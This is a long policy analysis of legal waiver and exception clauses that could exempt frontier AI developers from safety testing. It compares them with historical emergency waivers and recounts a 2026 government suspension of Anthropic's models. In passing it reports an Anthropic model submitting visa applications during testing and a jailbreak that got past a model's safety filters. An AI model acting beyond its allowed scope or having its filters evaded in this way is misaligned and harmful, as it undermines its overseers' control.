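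The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that military and intelligence AI be reliable and controllable, and forbids unlawful surveillance. It orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If officials copy the civilian waiver along with the safeguards, chief AI officers in defence and intelligence agencies will gain the same waiver power. The Pentagon also had 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the update might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

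The memorandum's only waiver is unusual because it relaxes restrictions on companies. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the government from using an AI system its personnel depend on, or disable or secretly change that system. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can set up a process for exceptions of up to one year, for example for tests, threat intelligence or critical missions, and its head must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These reports need not be public, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

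So a developer that insists on its own safeguards may need a waiver to keep its government business. An agency like the NSA, which according to news reports was beginning to use Anthropic's Mythos during the dispute, could use a waiver to justify the contract. How much this threatens usage limits like Anthropic's depends on what counts as an ability to prevent use. Anthropic had contract terms but no technical means of enforcing them, and it could argue that a customer's promise does not give the vendor that ability. The government would answer that the terms still prevent use by a customer who honours them.

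### Proposals for regulatory sandboxes and federal access

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations for them. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and how they would reduce those risks. The agency behind each regulation would review the request, but if it missed the deadline, the Office would assume the agency had no objection. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

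The bill would now have little effect on frontier model safety, because federal regulations impose hardly any duties on model developers. It would mostly help companies that sell AI for medicine, finance or transport. If Congress later created binding rules for frontier models and an agency wrote regulations under them, those regulations could become eligible for waivers, and the White House office would manage both the waivers and the national effort to lead in AI. Treating a regulator's silence as consent would matter most then, because a new regulator with few staff would miss deadlines. The European Commission's toolbox for strategic projects at least ruled out tacit approval for any project that needs an environmental assessment.

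In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where companies would test AI products under supervision while the government temporarily relaxed particular regulations in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services. The government suggested red lines for these tests, including consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights and workers' protections. If the government kept to them, the lab could not excuse a frontier developer from a safety duty. Britain has so far imposed few such duties by law, so, as in the American case, the proposal matters more as a precedent than for its direct effect.

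Some bills require so little of developers that an exception would hardly matter. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but would not make them wait for approval or fix what the NSA finds. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes no waiver in the bill, and there would be little reason to want one, since it would save a developer at most three weeks.

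Even so, a company in a hurry might find a way around the requirement. The penalty for failing to give access would be at least $100,000 a day, which is trivial for a leading developer, and the Attorney General would first have to give notice and seven days to comply. A penalty that small can work as an exception that nobody has to apply for, and it leaves no record of who decided to drop the safeguard. The law firm notes that the bill does not explain what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing when the 21 days run out. The firm did not expect the bill to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

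### How directly each clause reaches frontier models

The table ranks the clauses by how directly they affect the safety duties of companies that develop frontier models, starting with the most direct.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Conditions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Act, Article 2(8), testing before release | The model is not yet on the market or in service | The developer, at first | Other EU law still applies; real-world testing stays covered | The Commission, then the courts |
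| 2. AI Act, Article 52 | The model poses no systemic risk despite its size | The Commission | Well-supported arguments from the developer | EU courts |
| 3. SB 53, federal contracts | A strict conflict with a contract's terms | The developer, at first | Covers only the conflicting duty | California's Attorney General, then the courts |
| 4. AI Act, Article 2(3), military use | Exclusively military, defence or security purposes | The supplier or user, at first | None | Courts, if someone disputes the purpose |
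| 5. NSPM-11 | An agency needs a company that has acted against the policy | The agency's head | One year at most | Report to two presidential assistants |
| 6. Barrier Removal Board | A rule slows AI adoption | A Pentagon board | Non-statutory rules only | Inside the department |
| 7. Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Deputy secretary of defense | Legal review remains | Congressional oversight |
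| 8. M-25-21 | More risk overall, or an obstacle to critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer | Written, system-specific finding | Report to the OMB, public summary |
| 9. AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional public reasons | A national regulator | Limited period; system must meet the requirements | Other member states and the Commission |
| 10. SANDBOX Act (bill) | A company's request | White House office and the agency concerned | Plan to reduce risks; two years, renewable | The same office |

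Article 2(8) comes first because it could remove every duty in the AI Act during the stage when the 2026 escapes happened, without the developer having to ask permission. Article 52 reaches the same duties, but only for the models for which those duties matter least. The SB 53 clause is the weakest of the three because it covers only the conflicting duties in one state's law, but a developer could trigger it most easily, by signing a contract.

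Article 2(3) could rank higher if courts extended it from systems to models. NSPM-11 affects developers' voluntary limits, not their legal duties. The next three clauses change what the government checks before it uses a model, which still matters if a weapon uses a frontier model. Article 46 covers the four questions most fully but ranks near the bottom because nobody has extended it to frontier models. The SANDBOX Act ranks last because it isn't law and there are almost no frontier rules for it to waive.

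## What happened when safeguards were waived for earlier urgent projects

Most of the AI clauses are too new to have a record, but governments have set safeguards aside for urgent projects before, and in some cases researchers have measured the results. This section covers American meat plants and emergency medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US nuclear weapons complex, and German wind power after 2022.

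### Meat plants in the spring of 2020

In April 2020, COVID-19 was spreading quickly through American meat plants, where people work long shifts close together in cold rooms. State and local health officials began closing some of them. On 28 April, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (2020), citing the food supply. He wrote that closing one large beef plant could result in the loss of over 10 million servings in a day. He found that meat and poultry met the Defense Production Act's test for scarce and critical materials, and told Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue to ensure that processors kept operating.

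Trump's order targeted plant closures and did not suspend any health rule by name. It left in place joint guidance in which the CDC and OSHA, the federal agencies for disease control and workplace safety, advised companies to keep workers apart, but companies did not have to follow it. OSHA had already decided to concentrate its pandemic inspections on hospitals and similar workplaces, and the D.C. Circuit refused a union federation's request to make OSHA issue a binding standard.

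At first the Agriculture Department negotiated with companies and states instead of issuing orders to particular plants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). On 5 May Perdue wrote to governors and meat companies, telling closed plants to reopen once they had implemented the guidance and threatening further action under the Act. By 9 June he had announced that the industry was running at more than 95% of the previous year's capacity. The government got what it wanted within six weeks, but many plants would probably have reopened anyway, since most closures were short.

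Staff of a House subcommittee, then under Democratic control, later investigated how the order came about. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022) reports that Tyson Foods' lawyers drafted a proposed order, which an industry representative sent to the Agriculture Department a week before Trump signed his own. The representative described two aims, which were federal protection for the plants' ability to operate and some protection from lawsuits. (The Act's immunity clause was the attraction.)

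The investigators also concluded that the companies' warnings of a meat shortage were "flimsy if not outright false". Smithfield's chief executive had warned in public that a plant closure was pushing the country close to running short of meat. Three days later he asked industry representatives to announce that there was plenty of meat, enough to export. This is good evidence that companies exaggerated, but weaker evidence that the supply was never at risk, because 12 plants produce more than half of the country's beef and a few simultaneous closures could have mattered. The companies defended themselves when the report came out. Smithfield said it had spent more than $900 million protecting workers and was right to share its concerns with officials, according to Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022).

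Federal officials also overstated the order's powers. In August 2020 Merced County, California, told Foster Farms to suspend work at a chicken plant after an outbreak that infected at least 392 workers and killed eight. County officials told the investigators that the office of Mindy Brashears, the department's head of food safety, had said the Act prevented them from closing the plant. The subcommittee's staff say the order did not override local health powers. The department eventually settled for a 48-hour delay, and the plant stopped work on 31 August. Less stubborn county officials might have backed down, as Anthropic might have when Hegseth threatened it with the same Act.

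The department had meanwhile relaxed its own limit on poultry line speeds, which was normally 140 birds a minute. Under a programme it opened to all poultry plants in 2018, it let those with good production practices run at 175, and it granted 15 more of these waivers in April 2020. The programme did not depend on an emergency, but faster lines can force workers closer together and make it harder to keep a mask on.

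### What the county figures can and cannot show

The main evidence on harm is *Livestock Plants and COVID-19 Transmission* (Taylor, Boulos and Almond, 2020), later published in *PNAS*. It compared US counties with and without large meat plants up to 21 July 2020, controlling for income, population density, age, race, household size, nursing homes, prisons and other factors. The average county had about 8 cases per 1,000 people. Having a plant was associated with about 4 more cases per 1,000 and a 37% higher death rate.

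Scaled up to the country, this implied 236,000 to 310,000 extra cases, or 6 to 8% of the US total, and 4,300 to 5,200 extra deaths. Taylor and his colleagues estimated that for every infected plant worker, seven or eight other local people caught the virus.

Meat plants aren't randomly distributed across counties, so an unmeasured difference could still explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore used each county's livestock production in 1959 to predict where plants stand today, reasoning that farming in 1959 could hardly affect infections in 2020 by any other route. The link between plants and infections held in this test, when they compared plant counties only with similar counties, and when they accounted for testing rates in the 31 states that had the data. It shrank when they transformed the case counts to reduce the influence of a few extreme counties. The link is therefore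 much better established than the national totals, but the researchers avoid causal language even about the link.

The study measures the difference associated with having a plant nearby, and plants would have existed without Trump's order, so it cannot show what the order did. The order covered every plant in the country from the same day, so there were no plants outside it to compare with. The totals also include infections from March and April, before he signed it.

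The paper's findings on closures are more relevant. It has closure dates for 26 counties, where the average closure lasted nine days. Cases in those counties had been growing unusually fast, but three to four weeks after the closures they were growing more slowly than in counties with no plant. If closing plants slowed the virus, an order meant to prevent closures risked more infections. But outbreaks tend to subside after they peak anyway, and companies may have used the nine days to install better protection, which could explain the slowdown instead.

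The line-speed result is only suggestive. Of the 120 poultry plants in the sample, 48 had waivers to run their lines faster, and the rise in cases associated with those plants was about double that for other poultry plants, but the estimates were imprecise. The Agriculture Department replied that many plants had slowed their lines during the pandemic. This is a fair objection, because the researchers did not know which plants with waivers actually ran faster.

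A second county study, described in UC Davis' *Meatpacking Plants Increased COVID-19 Cases in US Counties*, attributed 334,000 cases and $11.2 billion in economic damage to large plants. It found that beef and pork plants more than doubled local infection rates, while chicken plants raised them by 20%. Tina Saitone, who led the study, said infection rates later fell to levels similar to those in other counties, partly because the plants had introduced many protective measures. The measures therefore seem to have worked, which makes it harder to defend leaving them voluntary in April, when infections were rising fastest.

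### Emergency medicines

Normally the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine only after its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Since 2004 the agency has been able to authorise products faster in declared emergencies, if it is reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. An authorisation ends with the emergency, and the FDA can withdraw it earlier. The agency used this power in very different ways during the pandemic.

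The FDA authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine on 28 March 2020, after Trump promoted them. The evidence consisted of laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. An internal review called this "minimal data", according to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020).

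The FDA did keep some protections. Only hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial were eligible, and doctors had to report what happened to them. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Many of those courses may never have reached a hospital, so nobody can calculate the true reporting rate. Even complete reporting could not have shown whether the drug worked, because the reports had no comparison group.

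RECOVERY, a large British trial, randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Of the 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received ordinary care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out any meaningful benefit. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. It also concluded that the recommended doses were too low to act on the virus in the body (FDA, 2020). Its reviewers based that conclusion partly on rereading the studies the agency had relied on in March.

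Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended the authorisation at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), pointing out that patients were dying, doctors had no standard treatment, and the agency changed course when better data arrived. But former FDA executives complained at the time, in an article that the Pulitzer Center republished, that the authorisation had jeopardised the research needed to find out whether the drugs worked. *Emergency Use Authorizations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Thomson and Nachlis, 2020) concludes that the agency should consult advisory committees before such decisions, because premature authorisations damage both public health and trust.

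For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA demanded much more than the clause required. Peter Marks, the official responsible, told the workshop that the agency had wanted clear and compelling results from large final-stage trials, public advisory meetings, and closer monitoring after release. Its main concession was to accept about two months of follow-up after the last dose instead of the longer period for a full licence. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled about 43,000 people. Eight people given the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19 after the second dose, compared with 162 given a placebo. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December 2020 and fully licensed it the following August.

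The trial had gaps. Marks accepted that data on children and pregnant women came late, though he blamed planning rather than the emergency procedure. A trial of that size also could not detect a very rare side effect. Monitoring detected one in another vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's, and US agencies paused its use in April 2021 after six reports of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses.

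In a third use of the same power, the FDA let makers of diagnostic tests certify their own products early in the pandemic so that more would reach the market. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, told the workshop that poor tests got through and the agency then had to have them redesigned or removed. He contrasted this with South Korea, which had a central facility for checking tests and approved them quickly. South Korea could do this without dropping the checks because it had prepared before the pandemic.

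Keeping the trials allowed the FDA to learn whether the vaccines worked before millions of people took them. The trials did not make the vaccines effective, just as more testing would not have made hydroxychloroquine work. Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, similarly said that emergency routes had served vaccines better than treatments because of the quality of the trials.

### The nuclear weapons complex

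The US government built its nuclear weapons plants during the Second World War and expanded them in the arms race with the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, both ran the plants and policed their safety because of secrecy and the need to keep producing plutonium. The 1974 reform of civilian nuclear regulation left the weapons plants to regulate themselves.

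The only rules protecting the public were the agency's own, which the public could not inspect. At Hanford in Washington state, the largest plutonium site, contractors poured liquid waste into the ground and stored the most dangerous material in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which are thought to have leaked. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

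The nuclear weapons plants came under outside law late and piecemeal. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee held that hazardous-waste and water-pollution laws applied to the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board that can only make recommendations. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver over environmental crimes, and the Energy Department signed a clean-up agreement for Hanford with Washington state and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Ohio could not fine the department for past waste violations at a uranium plant, and later that year Congress changed the law so that states could impose such fines.

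The Department of Energy has reported more than $500 billion in environmental liabilities each year since fiscal year 2019, most of it for the weapons sites. In 2025 it estimated that finishing the cleanup at Hanford alone would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The high estimate for Hanford can exceed the total for all sites because the two figures use different assumptions.

Both figures include costs that can't be blamed on self-regulation. Making plutonium produces dangerous waste under any regulator, private industry also handled waste badly in the 1950s, and nobody can say what the arms race would have looked like with inspectors at Hanford. But an unknown and probably large part of the bill comes from choices an outside inspector would have questioned, such as storing waste for decades in tanks designed to last about 20 years. Those choices were cheap at the time, and the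 people who made them did not have to budget for the later expense.

### German wind power after 2022

Germany's presumption of overriding public interest for renewable energy took effect in July 2022. Unlike the other cases, it waived no test, because it applies only in the final weighing of competing interests. German courts have used it against objections such as harm to the setting of listed buildings.

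Approvals of onshore wind power rose from a little over 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 14 in 2024, but the average permit time stayed at roughly two years. That average covers all permits granted in a given year, including those for applications filed before the reforms, so a real improvement would take time to appear. Still, the early pattern fits a rule that affects decisions but not deadlines.

Even the rise in approvals has several possible causes, because the government changed a great deal at once:

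- It required the German states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind by 2032.
- It standardised the assessment of birds at risk from turbines.
- It cut the protected distances around aviation radio beacons.
- It raised the price ceiling in the 2023 wind auctions by about a quarter, which made more projects worth proposing.
- From March 2023 it dropped the environmental impact assessment and the separate species assessment for projects in designated wind areas, using another article of the EU's emergency regulation.

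The last of these reforms did remove a safeguard, and operators there had to take protective measures based on existing data or pay into a species protection fund. Comparing national totals before and after the reforms cannot separate their effects. Comparing projects inside and outside the designated areas would work better, but developers choose their sites, and the easier sites are probably in those areas. Approval figures also don't measure the harm the old rules were meant to prevent. Measuring that harm would require counting birds and bats for years after the turbines start running.

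### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

| Case | Evidence before the decision | Could officials undo it? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Large randomised trials | Yes, for people not yet vaccinated | Public advisory meetings |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Small, weak studies | Yes, and they did after 79 days | None before authorisation |
| Meat plants | Known outbreaks, no trial of the precautions | The order, but not the infections | Counties that held out |
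| Nuclear weapons complex | Internal and mostly secret | Hardly | Almost none until the 1980s |
| German wind farms | Site assessments, later shortened in some areas | Partly, by stopping or removing turbines | Courts throughout |

The medicines differed most clearly in how much testing they had before the FDA acted. The agency was working under the same law in the same emergency, but it knew far more about the vaccines. Keeping the vaccine trials meant waiting some months, during which people died. The FDA shortened the wait by overlapping stages of work and reviewing data as they arrived, without compromising the comparison in the trials.

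The power to reverse a waiver is of little use unless someone is measuring the waiver's effects. The FDA could easily withdraw its hydroxychloroquine authorisation, but it needed a reason, and its own reporting system never produced one. It relied instead on a trial in another country. The authorisation may have made its own effects harder to measure.

Outside review had the most effect when the reviewer could stop something. Merced County was able to close the Foster Farms plant because it had kept its own legal power, even though a federal official told it otherwise. The OSHA guidance and the early internal rules at Hanford came from the same governments that wanted production to continue, and workers and neighbours had no way to enforce either. A reviewer with the power to stop work can still make the wrong decision, and a nervous county could close a plant that the country needs.

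Four cases cannot support a general rule about how waivers turn out. These cases are famous, and Congress seldom investigates waivers that caused no trouble, so they may not be representative. Their results are measured in infections, deaths, dollars and gigawatts, which cannot be added together. The hazards also differed, so plutonium might have left large costs even under good rules, and wind farms small ones even under bad rules. Only the medicines had controlled trials, and those tested the products, not the decision to waive safeguards.

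These cases can still show what is possible. The vaccines show that a government can move very fast and keep its most important test, so urgency alone does not prove that the test must be dropped. Hydroxychloroquine shows that a formal reporting duty can produce almost nothing. Estimating how often either happens would require a much larger sample, chosen before anyone knew the results.

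## Whether these clauses could excuse frontier AI in a race

No government has announced a plan to excuse frontier developers from safety tests because a rival might overtake them. The worry that one will is an inference from things that officials, companies and courts have done separately. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Governments will label frontier AI strategic.
2. An existing exception clause, or a new one that copies it, can reach rules on model safety.
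3. A rival's progress can supply both the overriding reason for an exception and the lack of alternatives.
4. Courts will defer to the government's judgement.
5. Once a government has granted one exception, more will follow.

A lasting exemption for the whole industry would need all five. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about 17%. They aren't independent, because a government set on winning a race would push for all of them at once, so the true figure is probably higher. A single hurried release would need much less, perhaps only a clause that covers the test and an official willing to use it.

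### Who calls frontier AI strategic

Governments already largely treat AI as strategically important. President Trump's December 2025 order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). His June 2026 order on frontier models treats advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service. The European Commission counts data centres and AI factories among its strategic sectors.

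This step is weak because calling frontier AI strategic doesn't determine its legal treatment. In Europe a strategic project gets defined legal advantages, but the phrase "AI dominance" in an American order doesn't suspend any rule. Governments also regulate some strategic things more tightly than ordinary ones, and two 2026 papers use the language of national security to ask for more government control of AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that AI belongs with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, for which the government defines the hazard and independent examiners check the safeguards. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of AI labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

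Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. An exemption for covered models would inherit this problem, since the director would in effect choose who got lighter treatment.

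### The order to switch off Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US government used its national security powers to restrict Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safety filters because it is for general use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

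The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. A company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government had taken part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Since the letter gave no details of the security concern, outsiders had little evidence for choosing between these accounts.

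The letter rested on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item.

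Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. A larger difficulty is that someone who types a question into Fable may not have received an export at all. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

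The department could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks that a model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology, which would make the authority plausible, though a ban on all foreign access would still depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked.

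No court decided the question. A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped its case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and agencies, to have access to Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

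Ten days after Trump signed a softened version of his order on frontier models, his administration took an American company's best models off the market. This is good evidence that a government that calls AI strategic will not always choose speed. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials used the wrong legal instrument for a contested safety intervention because export control was the only one available.

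The episode is weaker evidence that developers will face lasting controls. The letter required no test that Anthropic had skipped, and when Lutnick withdrew it, nothing binding replaced it. He imposed the restriction without a published standard and lifted it after private talks. An official with that much discretion can go easy on a company as readily as stop one. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to supply standards and a process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar system, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party, a government power to block models that failed, and protection against political favouritism.

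In October the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) reports that the force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. In November California and members of Congress proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the proposals don't define what would trigger these powers, which is also critics' usual complaint about exemptions.

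### Which safety rules an exception could reach

Exception clauses already apply to the buildings and power plants that AI depends on, but they don't change what a developer must do about the models it trains there.

State duties are the most vulnerable to being overridden. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a federal order under the Defense Production Act might displace part of it if other courts follow the judge who let the Sable pipeline keep running against California's objections. Trump's December order also set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with his policy. But the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law, not just with the president's policy, and few federal statutes cover model safety.

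Companies that sell to the military may have another legal protection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that protections written for makers of conventional weapons can cover AI companies, even for risks they should have foreseen. These protections would not exempt a developer from testing in advance, but they would reduce what it loses by skipping a test.

Few federal duties exist to waive, so the SANDBOX Act's waivers would affect model safety only if Congress passed the bill and then created safety rules for models. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. More immediately, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident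 Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site. Regulators in other fields offer similar protection because a company that expects punishment for reporting an incident has a reason not to report it. Such protection becomes an exemption from safety rules only if it also covers the carelessness that caused the incident.

European duties would be the hardest to remove with a borrowed clause. The presumption of overriding public interest guides how an authority weighs a wind farm against harm to birds. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, and has no step for weighing those risks against the model's benefits. Legislators would therefore have to add a derogation before a presumption in favour of granting it could have any effect. Nobody appears to have proposed this, and it would be hard to do quietly. Developers in a hurry could more simply argue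 from the existing exclusion for testing before release.

A company can relax its own safety policy without an exception clause. SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Company policies are probably the first place to look for safeguards weakening in a race, because a company can change them without asking an official, and the only public trace may be an edited document.

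### A rival's progress as the reason

Officials have cited the race to justify lighter rules, but not yet to justify a formal exemption. When Trump shelved the earlier draft of his June order, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy goes further, claiming that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

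The European test can help check how good this reason is. It doesn't apply to AI models, so the following case is hypothetical. Suppose a law requires eight weeks of independent tests for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a frontier model, and allows exceptions on the four conditions of the Habitats Directive. A developer finishes training on 1 June. Officials expect a foreign rival to release a comparable model on 1 July, and they want to let the developer release its model at once.

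The government fails almost immediately at measuring the damage. Under *Solvay*, an authority must know what the harm will be before it can weigh anything against it, and the government would learn that from the tests it wants to skip. Officials could point to tests of the developer's previous model, but they are in a hurry because the new model is an improvement, and the larger the improvement, the less the old results reveal about the new model.

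**Ruling out alternatives.** Whether officials can rule out alternatives depends largely on how narrowly they define the aim. No alternative will do if the aim is to have an American model on general release by 1 July, but there are several if the aim is to protect the country. The developer could give the model to the people who defend power grids and banks, as Anthropic did with Mythos in late June, and finish the tests before anyone else got it. It could run tests in parallel, much as vaccine makers overlapped stages of their trials in 2020, or the government could lend it testers and computing power. The Portuguese motorway case suggests that a government must study such options before it dismisses them.

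A developer can also lead without releasing its model, because it has its technical lead as soon as it has trained the model, and the armed forces can use a model that the public can't. A release mainly adds customers and income. The income matters to a race because it pays for the next model, but governments can compensate a developer for eight weeks of lost sales.

The Belgian reactor case separates the general aim of a secure electricity supply from a genuine and serious threat of blackouts, and only the threat is a strong enough reason to override protection of the most protected sites. The claim that a rival is a month behind resembles the general aim. It is true in almost any month of any race, so it would justify an exception for every model. Evidence that a hostile state was about to attack hospitals with a comparable model would be different, though it would support giving the model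 to the hospitals' defenders, not to everyone. The interests being weighed also differ from those in environmental law. When a government weighs a port against a mudflat, human interests are mostly on one side, whereas public safety is on both sides of a decision to exempt frontier AI.

### What could make up for a risk of catastrophe

The last of the four conditions is compensation, which in nature law means replacing what is lost with something of the same kind. Skipping tests raises the chance of a very large loss rather than causing a known one, so a government would need some way to compensate for the added risk.

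An exemption could require insurance or a compensation fund. California's definition of catastrophe includes a billion dollars of property damage, which a large company or an insurer might be able to pay. It also includes more than 50 deaths, and there a fund can only support the families. There might be no functioning company left to pay after the worst outcomes.

A better candidate is to reduce the same danger somewhere else first. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because before releasing a model, a developer could spend weeks helping the operators of vital systems repair their software. Disease monitoring and stocks of medicine might offset part of a biological risk. There is no obvious equivalent for a model that escapes human control, because nobody knows what to strengthen.

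Suppose skipping the tests adds a chance of one in 10,000 of an event that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, and a health programme that reliably saved 100 lives would balance it on average. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the world would be better off, but in the remaining case a million people would die and the programme would have saved only 100. Some people accept that trade because they think expected deaths are what matters, while others think a government may not gamble with losses on that scale. Those who accept it would also have to trust the figure of one in 10,000, and the skipped tests were the best way to check it. If the real chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives.

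A legislature that copied the European clause would therefore probably drop compensation or reduce it to a payment. This is a guess, but it fits the American environmental clauses described earlier, none of which requires an equivalent replacement for what is lost.

### How much judges take on trust

American courts did not treat national security as one kind of claim in 2026.

| Dispute | What the government claimed | What judges did |
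|---|---|---|
| Campbell coal plant | A shortage forecast for later years is an emergency | Rejected it, because the statute requires an imminent need |
| Tariffs | Foreign threats justify import duties | Did not examine the threats, and found no power to impose tariffs |
| Anthropic, in California | The company might sabotage military systems | Rejected it, because the evidence pointed to retaliation |
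| Anthropic, in Washington | Claude might fail when the military needed it | Accepted it, citing tasks that Claude had refused |
| Sable pipeline | Military bases need the oil | Let the order override state law, but not excuse a breach of a court decree |
| Fable and Mythos | Foreign intelligence services might use the models | Gave no ruling, because the government withdrew the order |

Judges examined the limits of statutes closely but were much more reluctant to question whether a threat was real. The California ruling for Anthropic is the exception, because the government's own documents had undermined its account. If a developer got an exemption because of a rival's progress, a judge would probably ask whether the law allowed officials to waive that test, and would be unlikely to ask how close the rival was. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how the clause was worded. A judge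 could check whether there was "an imminent release by a foreign adversary" if the clause required one, but would have nothing to check if it let an official act whenever he "deems" it necessary.

Deference may matter less than who would sue. When the government switched off Fable, a customer went to court within 11 days. If it waived a test, the developer would welcome it, and everyone else would bear a small additional risk. American federal courts generally hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Neighbours could challenge the clean-air exemptions because they breathe the air. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, and the office might not learn of a secret federal waiver.

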